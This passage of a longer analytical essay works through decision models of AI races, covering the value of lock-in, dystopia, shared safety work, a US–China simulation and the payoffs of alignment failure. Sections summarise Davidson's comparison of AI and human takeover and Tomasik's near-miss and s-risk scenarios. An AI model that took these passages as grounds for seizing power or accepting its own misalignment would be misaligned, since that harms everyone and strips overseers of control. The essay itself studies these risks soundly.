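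A limit on humanity's own contribution would help more, but its effect depends on how a view combines good and bad things. If the view limits each separately, one star system's worth of bad things can be enough to keep a civilisation that fills the reachable universe from being mostly great. If it subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, a flawed world can still be close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this second version the main easygoing view, but they think it has strange consequences. On this view, a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things would together be worth no more than extinction, and adding a single happy star system would make the whole mostly great.

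These objections weaken the easygoing view without refuting it. Moorhouse himself says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that such views are not totally doomed. He also warns against assuming that a world worth a tiny fraction of the best must be barren. The present world with all its suffering removed might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best.

A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but planes are common because people design them to fly. A near-term lock-in would be harmful partly because it could stop people from aiming at something better.

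The low value of most worlds affects how much risk of doom a party in a race should accept. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival times the average value of the future if humanity survives. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) uses example figures of 80% for survival and 10% for value, which give an expected value of 0.08. A policy that lowered the chance of survival to 76% would break even if it raised the average value of surviving futures from 10% to about 10.5%. If surviving futures were already worth 80% of the best, the same policy would have to raise their value to about 84%.

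So someone who thinks most surviving worlds are mediocre has more reason to care about how the future goes, and may accept more danger to improve it. This does not automatically favour racing, because a slower project could improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the future if it gave people more time to work on alignment and think about what they want.

### How bad a terrible world can be

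Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three moral views in a simple example. The unbounded view sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second view limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. They made up the values in the middle columns of the table for illustration.

The last two columns give the expected values of two options they also describe. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The calculation treats eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

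| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The figure of −10,000 comes from assuming that goodness has a limit and badness does not. More happiness then eventually adds very little value, while more suffering always makes things worse. As a result, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future roughly cancels out a near-certain eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that human extinction may be preferable on this view, since it rules out the worst futures.

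Suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, leads in the same direction. As the limit on goodness falls, the badness of the worst future grows relative to the goodness of the best, and the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Under that view, a perfect utopia is no better than extinction, so the two cannot have the values 1 and 0, and a race model would need some other outcome to set its unit.

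On views that treat good and bad symmetrically, the worst future is worth about −1. If such a view is unbounded, a small terrible world can be worth close to zero, since a dystopia around a single star would matter about as little as a utopia there. Grace's −5% could describe a fairly small terrible world, or a large one in which the bad only slightly outweighs the good, but it is far from the worst that either view allows.

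A limit on badness would also rule out very large negative values, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such limits implausible. Close to the limit, a vast amount of extra suffering would hardly lower the value of the world, so a small benefit could justify adding it. They also find it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible world is much worse than the best is good.

Someone who is unsure which view is right cannot simply average the rows. With equal weights, the safety-focused option scores 0.53 and the upside-focused option −333, but this assumes that going from extinction to the best future matters equally on every view. Utility scales alone don't allow that comparison between views, just as they don't allow it between people.

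The unbounded view and the view that limits only goodness count bad things in the same way. One alternative therefore treats the worst future as equally bad on both, which makes one unit on the unbounded scale count as 10,000 units on the other. The safety-focused option then scores about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about any of the three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same two rankings. Another method, which gives each view the same spread of values, puts the options close together, with safety slightly ahead.

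MacAskill thinks a dictator's lock-in may be especially bad because people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, but he gives no probability for it. For Grace's Alice, the choice between all speed and all safety reversed when a terrible world was worth less than −1.73. That threshold is lower than the −1 of the symmetric views but far above −10,000.

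### When a lock-in branch changes the decision

Even an extremely bad lock-in makes no difference to a choice if it is equally likely whatever happens. Suppose there is a probability ℓ of a lock-in worth v, whatever a party chooses and whoever wins. The party's expected utility changes from EU to

**(1 − ℓ) × EU + ℓ × v.**

This only rescales every option's expected utility and adds a constant, so the best option stays the same.

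The small tree with developers A and B shows what happens in other cases. If A races, A and B each have a 35% chance of winning with an aligned AI, and there is a 30% chance of doom. If A holds back, the chances are 27% for A, 49% for B and 24% for doom. In this example, an aligned AI always leads to utopia, worth 1, unless there is a terrible lock-in, worth −5. Doom is worth 0.

| Chance of a terrible lock-in | A races | A holds back | Better choice |
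|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.760 | hold back |
| 10% whatever happens | 0.130 | 0.184 | hold back |
| 10% if either side wins with an aligned AI | 0.280 | 0.304 | hold back |
| 10% if B wins with an aligned AI | 0.490 | 0.466 | race |
| 10% if B wins with an aligned AI, and 5% if A does so after racing | 0.385 | 0.466 | hold back |

In the third row, the lock-in does not quite cancel, even though both winners are equally prone to it, because it can only follow an aligned victory and holding back makes an aligned victory more likely. As long as an aligned victory is better than doom on average, A should hold back. But if the lock-in is worth less than −9, an aligned victory is worse than doom on average, and the formula favours racing because racing makes doom more likely. A modeller who adds a very bad lock-in to the aligned branch alone can get this result unintentionally.

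If only B's victories can lead to a lock-in, A faces a trade-off. Holding back lowers the chance of doom by 6 percentage points, but it raises the chance that B wins with an aligned AI by 14 points. With probability ℓ, such a victory is worth v instead of 1. A should therefore race if 0.14 × ℓ × (1 − v) is more than 0.06, or

**ℓ × (1 − v) > 0.43.**

| Value of B's lock-in | A should race if its probability is above |
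|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0 | 43% |
| −1 | 21% |
| −10 | 3.9% |
| −10,000 | about 1 in 23,000 |

Valuing a mediocre world at 0.2 instead of 0 makes only a modest difference, and at either value, racing is justified only if B is quite likely to cause the lock-in. For a terrible world, the choice of moral view can matter more than everything else in the tree. If a terrible world is valued at −10,000, A would race because of a risk far too small for anyone to estimate with confidence.

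The last row of the earlier table adds the effect of haste. MacAskill gives reasons why a rapid transition would probably encourage lock-in. Dangerous technologies and disruptive new ideas would arrive within a few years, and governments would want surveillance and other tools to keep control. The people in power would also have had little time to think about their values. He does not estimate how much speeding up a project raises the chance of lock-in.

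In this example, a small effect would be enough to make A hold back. If B's aligned victories lead to a lock-in worth −5 in 10% of cases, A should hold back if its own hurried victories do so in more than about 1.1% of cases. A worse lock-in raises this threshold, but never above 4%. Once the lock-in is bad enough, its exact value no longer matters, and A should race only if its hurried victories are less than 40% as likely to lead to it as B's aligned victories.

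## How much it matters who wins

The friend in Grace's dialogue thinks that even a very dangerous race can be worth winning, because "in that sliver of happy worlds so much is at stake".

### What the few good futures are worth

Suppose that whoever wins has a 10% chance of building an aligned AI. One side values its own aligned victory at 0.2, its rival's at 0.1 and doom at 0, and each side is equally likely to win. The race is then worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.015 to this side, which could improve on that in two ways:

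- Raising its own chance of winning by ten percentage points adds 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.001.
- Raising the chance of alignment by one point, whoever wins, adds 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015.

Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is therefore worth about as much as raising the chance of alignment by two thirds of a point. Although this side values its own victory twice as highly as its rival's, it should not speed up to gain those ten points if doing so lowers the chance of alignment by one point for everyone.

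0.001 of the whole future is still enormous, as the friend would probably answer, but 0.0015 is larger, and a bigger future multiplies both numbers equally. Pessimism about alignment also weakens the friend's case, because winning matters only if the winner's AI is aligned. With a 90% chance of alignment, a ten-point increase in the chance of winning would be worth as much as a six-point increase in the chance of alignment.

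The exchange rate depends much more on how this side values its rival's victory.

| Value of the rival's aligned victory | Ten points of winning chance are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.05 points of alignment chance |
| 0.1 | 0.67 points |
| 0 | 2 points |
| −0.1 | 6 points |

At −0.2, an aligned AI is worth nothing on average, because the two sides are equally likely to control it. Shared progress on alignment then has no value, and only winning matters.

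These figures assume that safety work helps both sides. If it improves only this side's AI, raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point adds 0.001 in the second row, as much as raising the chance of winning by ten points.

### A simulation of a race with China

A Monte Carlo analysis from July 2024 applies this kind of reasoning to the United States and China. Such an analysis draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times and averages the results. The author expected the 2024 analysis to favour restraint, but it slightly favoured racing.

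The analysis sets the value of extinction at 0 and the average value of an AI built by an international consortium, under no time pressure, at 1. Other outcomes can be worth more than 1. The last column multiplies each average value by the chance of avoiding doom.

| Result | Chance of doom | Average value without doom | Standard deviation (spread) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.855 |
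| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| China builds the AI unopposed | 15% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.723 |
| Consortium builds the AI | 2% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.980 |

If the US holds back, China builds the AI for certain, and the result is worth about 0.72. If the US races, the result is worth 0.855 when it wins and 0.64 when it loses. Racing is therefore better if the US has more than about a 38% chance of winning. In the simulation it wins about 53% of the time, which makes racing worth 0.754.

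Roughly two fifths of the gap in value between an American and a Chinese victory comes from the assumption that China would be less careful, and the rest comes from the value assigned to the world each would create.

The author then modelled a case in which the US puts its effort into persuading China to join a consortium, and China builds the AI alone if persuasion fails. With a 10% chance of success, this is worth 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance, it is worth 0.774, slightly more. The author reported 20% as the point at which persuasion beats racing, but tested only those two figures, and the break-even point is about 12%. The difference matters because the imaginary sceptic in the analysis considers 10% reasonable but 20% too high to believe.

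One reader, who advocated an international project and did not want anyone to pause alone, pointed out that requiring even a 12% chance of a consortium is too demanding if the US can return to racing when talks fail. Any chance of a consortium is then an improvement, provided that the US does not lose its lead by negotiating and China does not secretly break the agreement.

### What changes the result

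The small advantage for racing depends on doom rates meant to represent a typical reader's view, not the author's. In a later discussion, the author estimated the risk of doom at about 60% overall, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If 60% is the rate in a race whoever wins, an American victory is worth 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and an unopposed Chinese project is worth 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47. The US should then hold back even if it is certain to win.

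Strong views about a Chinese victory could reverse the advice again. Suppose that an aligned Chinese victory has the same value with or without a race, and that the US wins 53% of races. With the original doom rates, racing is better if a Chinese victory is worth less than about 0.96, which is slightly more than the value of an American victory. With the later rates, racing is better only if a Chinese victory is worth less than about 0.56.

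A much smaller change is enough if it affects only the unopposed Chinese project. Cutting that project's chance of doom from 15% to 11% makes holding back the better choice. Another reader, whose own model had found racing to be bad, thought an unhurried China would probably be safer than a hurried US. Someone else accused the author of assuming the conclusion, because the analysis says success at alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is and not much on effort. The author replied that effort does matter in the numbers, since a consortium cuts the risk from 10% to 2%.

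Correcting the timelines has the opposite effect. The analysis puts China about a year behind the US, but it draws the two countries' finishing dates independently from distributions that span decades, so the one-year lead hardly matters. A reader suggested setting China's date one year after the American one, give or take a year. With that change, the US wins about 84% of races, racing is worth 0.82, and the break-even chance for a consortium rises to about 38%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports a larger American lead, at least in computing power, estimating that the US has ten times as much as China.

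But a large lead also makes it easier to slow down without losing, which the analysis leaves out. If the US could halve its own risk of doom to 5% by slowing down, it would gain as long as its chance of winning stayed above about 69%. Several readers wanted this kind of middle course.

They also objected that China in the model does not respond to anything the US does. Suppose that American restraint sometimes led China to slow down too, giving each side an even chance of winning and a 5% risk of doom. That result would be worth about 0.86, so restraint would beat racing at the original 53% if China reciprocated at least 24% of the time. The author agreed that this was a weakness and regretted not knowing how to model China's response.

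The sceptic in the analysis also objected that values should follow lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, instead of normal ones. Changing the shape would not affect the comparison of averages if the averages stayed the same, but it would change which worlds go into them. Under the normal distributions, about 5% of aligned Chinese victories in a race are worse than extinction, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 American ones, but hardly any Chinese victory is worth less than −1. Replacing 1% of Chinese victories with worlds worth −10 would raise the advantage of racing from about 0.03 to 0.08. A lognormal distribution starting at zero would exclude all worlds with negative values.

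These numbers are guesses, and one reader thought it would be better just to rank the outcomes. The author replied that a decision needs probabilities as well as a ranking. Even with guessed numbers, the calculation shows that a difference of four percentage points in the probability of doom matters more here than the choice of distribution.

### How far apart are the two victories?

The author gave several reasons for valuing a Chinese victory as highly as 0.8. Most governments would probably not use the resources of the universe wisely. There is perhaps a 35% chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves. Daily life in China seems tolerable for most people, although the author treats the persecution of the Uyghurs as a glaring exception. Which country dominates during a transition may not matter much in the long run, just as a visitor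 to modern Europe might not notice if Carthage had beaten Rome.

A reader replied that the visitor would probably notice if Carthage had then built a superhuman AI aligned to its values. This is a good objection. Past victories faded because later generations could change what the winners had built, and a lock-in would prevent such changes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for racing assumes a much wider gap between a democratic and an authoritarian winner. He writes that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian winner might abolish free elections everywhere and make its control of the population permanent, while a democracy might leave other countries alone or help them become democratic. Sharing the gains would also cost the winner little, since automated factories could make the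 whole world rich.

People outside the US and China may see less difference between the two winning. For them, a winner's foreign policy could matter more than how it treats its own citizens, and some argue that China has intervened abroad less than the US. Others answer that a country can conquer a great deal by attacking only its neighbours, and point to Taiwan. Past foreign policy is weak evidence of how either country would act after winning, because both have always had rivals strong enough to resist them.

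*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that racing is morally right, which requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. An American official might value a Chinese victory at close to 0 when judging the national interest and at 0.8 when judging what is morally right. Grace similarly complains that people who ask what "we" should do about AI often mean the United States, without considering whether that is the group they should be speaking for.

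### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then lower two of its payoffs.

| A country's choice and its rival's | Case for racing | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
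| Race while the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first reduction reflects catastrophes that alignment would not prevent, such as misuse of an obedient AI, a preventive war by the losing side, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Nuclear deterrence could fail if AI helped one side find the other's submarines or left leaders less time to check a warning. Preventing these disasters requires laws and agreements, which take time. Racing would also leave less time for technical safety work. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it.

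The second reduction reflects doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. A small lead might not be enough. A rival could steal the model, and AI companies would struggle to stop a determined state from doing so. The rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce a bigger lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human stayed in control.

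In the final column, a country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because racing against a restrained rival is worth the same as mutual restraint. But against a racing rival, racing is still better, since it is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 3, the game would be a stag hunt, and a country should hold back once it was more than two thirds sure that its rival would too.

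Their own arguments also justify changing the payoff of 0 for holding back while the rival races. If the winner cannot dominate the world, 0 is too low a payoff for losing. Raising it above 1, the payoff for mutual racing, would make holding back the better response to a rival that races. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing below 0 would have the same effect, and they suggest that extinction may indeed be much worse than a rival's domination. The dispute is then about whether losing is worse than a dangerous race, which depends on how bad the rival's rule would be.

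Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They consider such certainty unrealistic. In mid-2025 they saw no real AGI race under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that starts racing because it fears its rival will could therefore prompt the rival to race.

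They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties, along with joint work on safety and on preventing misuse. Deterrence is more doubtful. Each side would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. This might gain time, but better algorithms would eventually make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If sabotage stopped working, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missiles.

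### Would any human winner do about as well?

If Grace is right that any human winners would have a similar chance of reaching utopia, it hardly matters which side wins with an aligned AI. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines a strong version of this idea, in which people in power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of its early readers thought that even a global dictator might do so.

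Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical. People agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and those who wanted similar things before may then want very different ones. AI advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but a ruler might ask them only how to get what he already wants, as politicians often do with human advisers.

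They also doubt that a correct morality, if one exists, would solve the problem, because it might seem so strange that people would refuse to follow it. If none exists, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. MacAskill now puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

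Who wins can matter even if every winner is likely to do badly. If one side has a 6% chance of creating an excellent world and the other 3%, with anything else worth nothing, the difference is only three percentage points, but the first side's victory is worth twice as much. A ten-point gain in its chance of winning would then justify the same loss of alignment as it did with values of 0.2 and 0.1.

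The people who control the AI may matter more than the country they come from. Forethought warns that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has good values. An American victory that left a handful of people in charge could lose much of the advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from democracy.

### A winner who shares

A winner could still leave room for the values of a loser who disagrees with it. Forethought imagines one group that wants a comfortable, familiar utopia and a smaller group that wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get almost everything they want. If each group would offer this split after winning, neither has much reason to race.

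Sharing is harder when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Suppose each considers the other's use worthless and the winner keeps a fixed share. The chance of alignment is again 10%, and each side is equally likely to win.

| Share the winner keeps | Own aligned victory | Rival's aligned victory | Ten points of winning chance are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 2 points of alignment chance |
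| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 point |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |

Sharing helps because neither side has to cut corners to win. It does not make the future itself better, since an aligned AI is worth 0.5 on average in every row. Sometimes the two sides can do better than dividing things up. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, they might build a society that is both happy and wise, which each could value at 0.9.

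Rivals who resemble each other can be harder to satisfy than rivals who don't. For example, two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Dividing power also lets each side threaten the other. One side could promise to do something the other considers terrible, such as mistreating animals, unless it gets more resources. Suppose two sides split everything equally, but 2% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way is ten times as bad as a well-used unit is good. The future is then worth 0.49 − 0.2 = 0.29 to each side, less than the 0.5 each would expect from a 50% chance of taking everything.

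Great wealth might lead a winner to share, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to do good. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year. Trade gives a winner a better reason to share, but only if the loser still has something to offer, and a country that has lost to a rival with complete military dominance may not.

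Before the race ends, the two sides could agree to share, but that promise would be as hard to enforce as a windfall clause. They could also disagree about what a fair share is. If disaster is certain when both countries race, one might settle for a one-in-five chance of winning, and a rival that knows this could refuse to slow down. Superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody can break, but the two sides need to trust each other before anyone has built it.

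## What alignment failure leads to, and who bears the loss

Sharing the prize helps only if the winner's AI is aligned. If it is not, race models usually give both sides the same low payoff, often 0. This assumes that misaligned AIs all lead to about equally bad worlds, and that a party that took no risks loses as much as the party that caused the failure.

### From careless work to doom

Careless work makes misalignment more likely, but a misaligned AI does not always cause doom. Armstrong and colleagues do not treat misalignment as a separate step, so in their model an AI built with no precautions always ends in disaster. Grace does, and in her example a misaligned AI causes doom only 7% of the time and a mediocre lock-in another 7%.

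Let m be the chance that a carelessly built AI is misaligned, A the value of an aligned victory and F the average value of the worlds that follow misalignment. A careless victory is then worth

**(1 − m) × A + m × F.**

If the chance of alignment failure, m, is 40% and half of all misaligned AIs cause doom, the chance of doom is 20%. A modeller who uses m as the chance of doom would overestimate the risk of doom by a factor of two.

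A party's enmity also depends on F, the value it places on alignment failure. Enmity is the difference in value, to that party, between its own aligned victory and its rival's, divided by the difference between its own aligned victory and F. The better the party considers the worlds after failure, the larger its enmity, even if its opinion of its rival stays the same.

### How a misaligned AI could leave something of value

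In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes an AI that wants good things from an AI that can itself suffer or be happy. He thinks the AI's wants matter more for the long-run future, because they determine what it does with everything else. A happy AI could still fill the universe with things nobody else would value.

One of Christiano's examples is a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. Researchers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and hand over control. These people would not be carrying out anyone's instructions, so they would count as misaligned here, but they might still use the future well. Part of Christiano's case for trusting them is a version of the golden rule, under which a civilisation that would hand over control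 in our position may deserve to receive it. However, the researchers would have to judge the character of an alien society before giving it power, which could be as hard as alignment.

Even if people knew how to build a good successor of this kind, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI, because its owners could think for longer and still hand over control later. That advantage disappears if the winner uses its aligned AI for a near-term lock-in.

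*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces much of the pessimism about misaligned AI to the stereotype of a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People often assume that an AI's preferences will be alien or random without extraordinary effort. If developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaving decently, a partial failure might still leave them with many recognisable values.

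Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. Davidson also finds today's AIs kinder and more honest than most people.

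An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, however, and Davidson considers how much this changes the comparison. Suppose that AIs' values average 0.6 on some scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and humans' values average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both follow a bell curve and only those below 0.3 would seize power, the AIs that seize power average 0.07 and the humans who do average 0.23. The AIs that seize power are worse than their human counterparts, even though AIs are better on average, because AIs' values vary more.

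Davidson then gives a reason to discount this calculation. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts limits on how it pursues them. Developers could fail to teach it restraint but still teach it to care about people. Davidson also expects, as MacAskill does, that people who seize power will be worse than most.

The weakest part of the argument is its projection from current AIs to future ones. Davidson expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks and reward them for finishing, which could produce a drive for efficiency and little concern for anyone's welfare. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about the conclusion. One recalled that several people there had already decided that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

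If Davidson is right, a misaligned AI can be better than an aligned AI controlled by a would-be dictator. Suppose a party with such a rival values its own aligned victory at 1, failure at 0.1 and the rival's aligned victory at 0.05. Its enmity is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, above the limit in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This party would not want to share safety research with its rival, because it would prefer the rival's AI to fail.

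### Why near-success could be worse than extinction

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, describes "near misses", in which developers get alignment almost right and the small remaining error is disastrous. An AI that cares about minds like ours but misunderstands something about them might create enormous numbers of them and make them miserable, whereas an AI that aims only to make paperclips has little reason to create such minds.

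Tomasik's simplest case is a sign error, in which developers give an AI a perfect description of human values but a mistake makes it minimise them instead of maximising them. A more accurate description makes the result worse. In a second, somewhat more realistic case, an AI is instructed to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind in this case because the AI is not trying to cause it.

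Small errors already cause this kind of harm between people. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the email account of the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. Neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have led to this.

The chance of a near miss should be close to zero if nobody does alignment research, because no AI would come close to the target, and zero if the research succeeds completely. The chance peaks somewhere in between, so more safety work can make the worst outcome more likely if a project hasn't yet reached the peak.

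A formula with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose an AI built with safety level s is aligned with probability s and a near miss with probability 0.01 × s × (1 − s). An aligned AI is worth 1, a near miss −200 and any other failure 0. The expected value is

**s − 2s(1 − s).**

The expected value is 0 with no safety work, −0.125 at a safety level of 25%, 0 again at 50% and 0.48 at 80%. Although the chance of a near miss never exceeds 0.25%, a project that will stop short of 50% would do better to skip safety work. In Grace's example, Alice's research raises Bob's safety level from 0 to 50%, which would gain her nothing on these assumptions.

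The reversal depends on a near miss being far worse than utopia is good. This holds on moral views that limit how good the world can be but not how bad. If a near miss is worth −1, it lowers the expected value by at most 0.0025. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, even a tiny chance of a near miss matters. In a calculation he calls simplistic, Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth. If the chance of a sign error, which would make the AI maximize suffering instead, were above one in a million, the expected harm would outweigh the benefit.

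He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than ordinary failures. An AI that understood people fairly well might at least avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate minds in pain if that helped it make paperclips. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes a similar danger. If an indifferent AI found that worker programs capable of pain did their jobs best, it might create vast numbers of them. How likely this is depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

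Tomasik prefers research on avoiding near misses to simply increasing or decreasing the amount of alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists such research among its more robust options. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The next table compares four assumptions about what misalignment leads to. A party's own aligned victory is worth 1, its rival's is worth 0.9, and a careless project has a 40% chance of producing a misaligned AI.

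| What follows misalignment | Average value of failure | Value of a careless victory | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom every time | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Doom half the time, otherwise a world worth 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| The worlds in Grace's example | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Doom in 99 cases out of 100, a near miss worth −200 in the other | −2 | −0.20 | 0.03 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, safety is μ/(2e), where μ is the highest possible capability and e is enmity. At μ = 0.3, both teams choose full safety in every row except the third, where they choose about 20%. They take more risks there because they lose so little from an alignment failure.

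Doom does not have to be worth 0 in every case. Losing control to a misaligned AI might be worse than an extinction that leaves the universe empty, because the AI could spread through space and keep out the successors that MacAskill thinks might replace humanity.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

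These answers are about three years old. They are also hard to use in a race model because the survey did not ask separately about each possible winner, or about aligned and misaligned AI. An extremely bad outcome could be a misaligned AI that kills everyone or an aligned AI that serves a tyrant, and more safety work would prevent only the first.

Two researchers could also agree on a 5% chance of extinction for different reasons. The first thinks 5% of AIs will be misaligned and all of those will kill everyone. The second thinks half will be misaligned, but only a tenth of those will kill everyone and the rest will turn out as well as an aligned AI. Failure is worth 0 to the first and 0.9 to the second. If both value a rival's aligned victory at 0.95 and their own side's at 1, their enmities are 0.05 and 0.5. The second should be willing to give up much more safety for a better chance of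 winning.

### A loss that both sides share

The loss from failure affects a party's choice only as far as that choice changes the party's chance of suffering it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan compares a leader, who deploys an AI first, with a follower, who does not. With probability π, the AI is aligned and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. Only the leader pays the investment cost, I.

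- Leader: **(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**
- Follower: **SπV − (1 − π)D**

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows. The difference between the two payoffs is (1 − 2S)πV − I, which does not contain D, so the size of the disaster gives a player no reason to prefer following to leading.

Suppose V is 100, the chance of alignment is 60%, investment costs 10 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0.

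| Loss from disaster, D | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Leading beats following if V is above | Leading has a positive payoff if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | −20 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 | 17 | 150 |
| 2,000 | −750 | −800 | 50 | 17 | 1,350 |

Tan calls the range between the last two thresholds the suicide region. In it, a player expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose even more by letting the rival deploy. When D is 200, the region runs from 17 to 150. A larger D raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the region grows. The paper's printed condition for the region to exist is wrong, and correcting it strengthens the result, because any D above 0 is enough if the winner takes everything.

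Tan assumes that both players lose the same amount, and lists this among the model's limitations. The cancellation would still hold if one player lost 200 and the other 2,000, because each compares its own payoff as leader with its own payoff as follower. But it holds only if the chance of disaster is the same whoever leads.

If the players think their projects differ in safety, D matters again, because the advantage of leading then includes D multiplied by the difference between the player's own chance of alignment and its rival's. Tan calls this the saviour premium. A player who puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50% gains an extra 20 from leading if D is 200, and an extra 200 if D is 2,000. Tan names Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who justify speed by claiming to be safer than their competitors. If two rivals both believe this of themselves, at least one is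 wrong, but the fear of disaster makes both hurry.

The same term makes waiting better if the rival is safer. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of alignment and the player has a 60% chance. The advantage of leading is now 50 − 0.1D, so the player should let the rival go first if D is above 500. The result is the same if the two projects start out equally safe but the rival would deploy later, after more safety research had raised its chance to 70%.

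### Why the suicide region is a stag hunt

Tan's result seems to contradict the models in which a large enough loss from disaster supports a pause, such as those of Papenhausen and of Abraham and colleagues. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe two countries that have not yet decided whether to race, whereas in his model the race is under way and each player expects the other to deploy.

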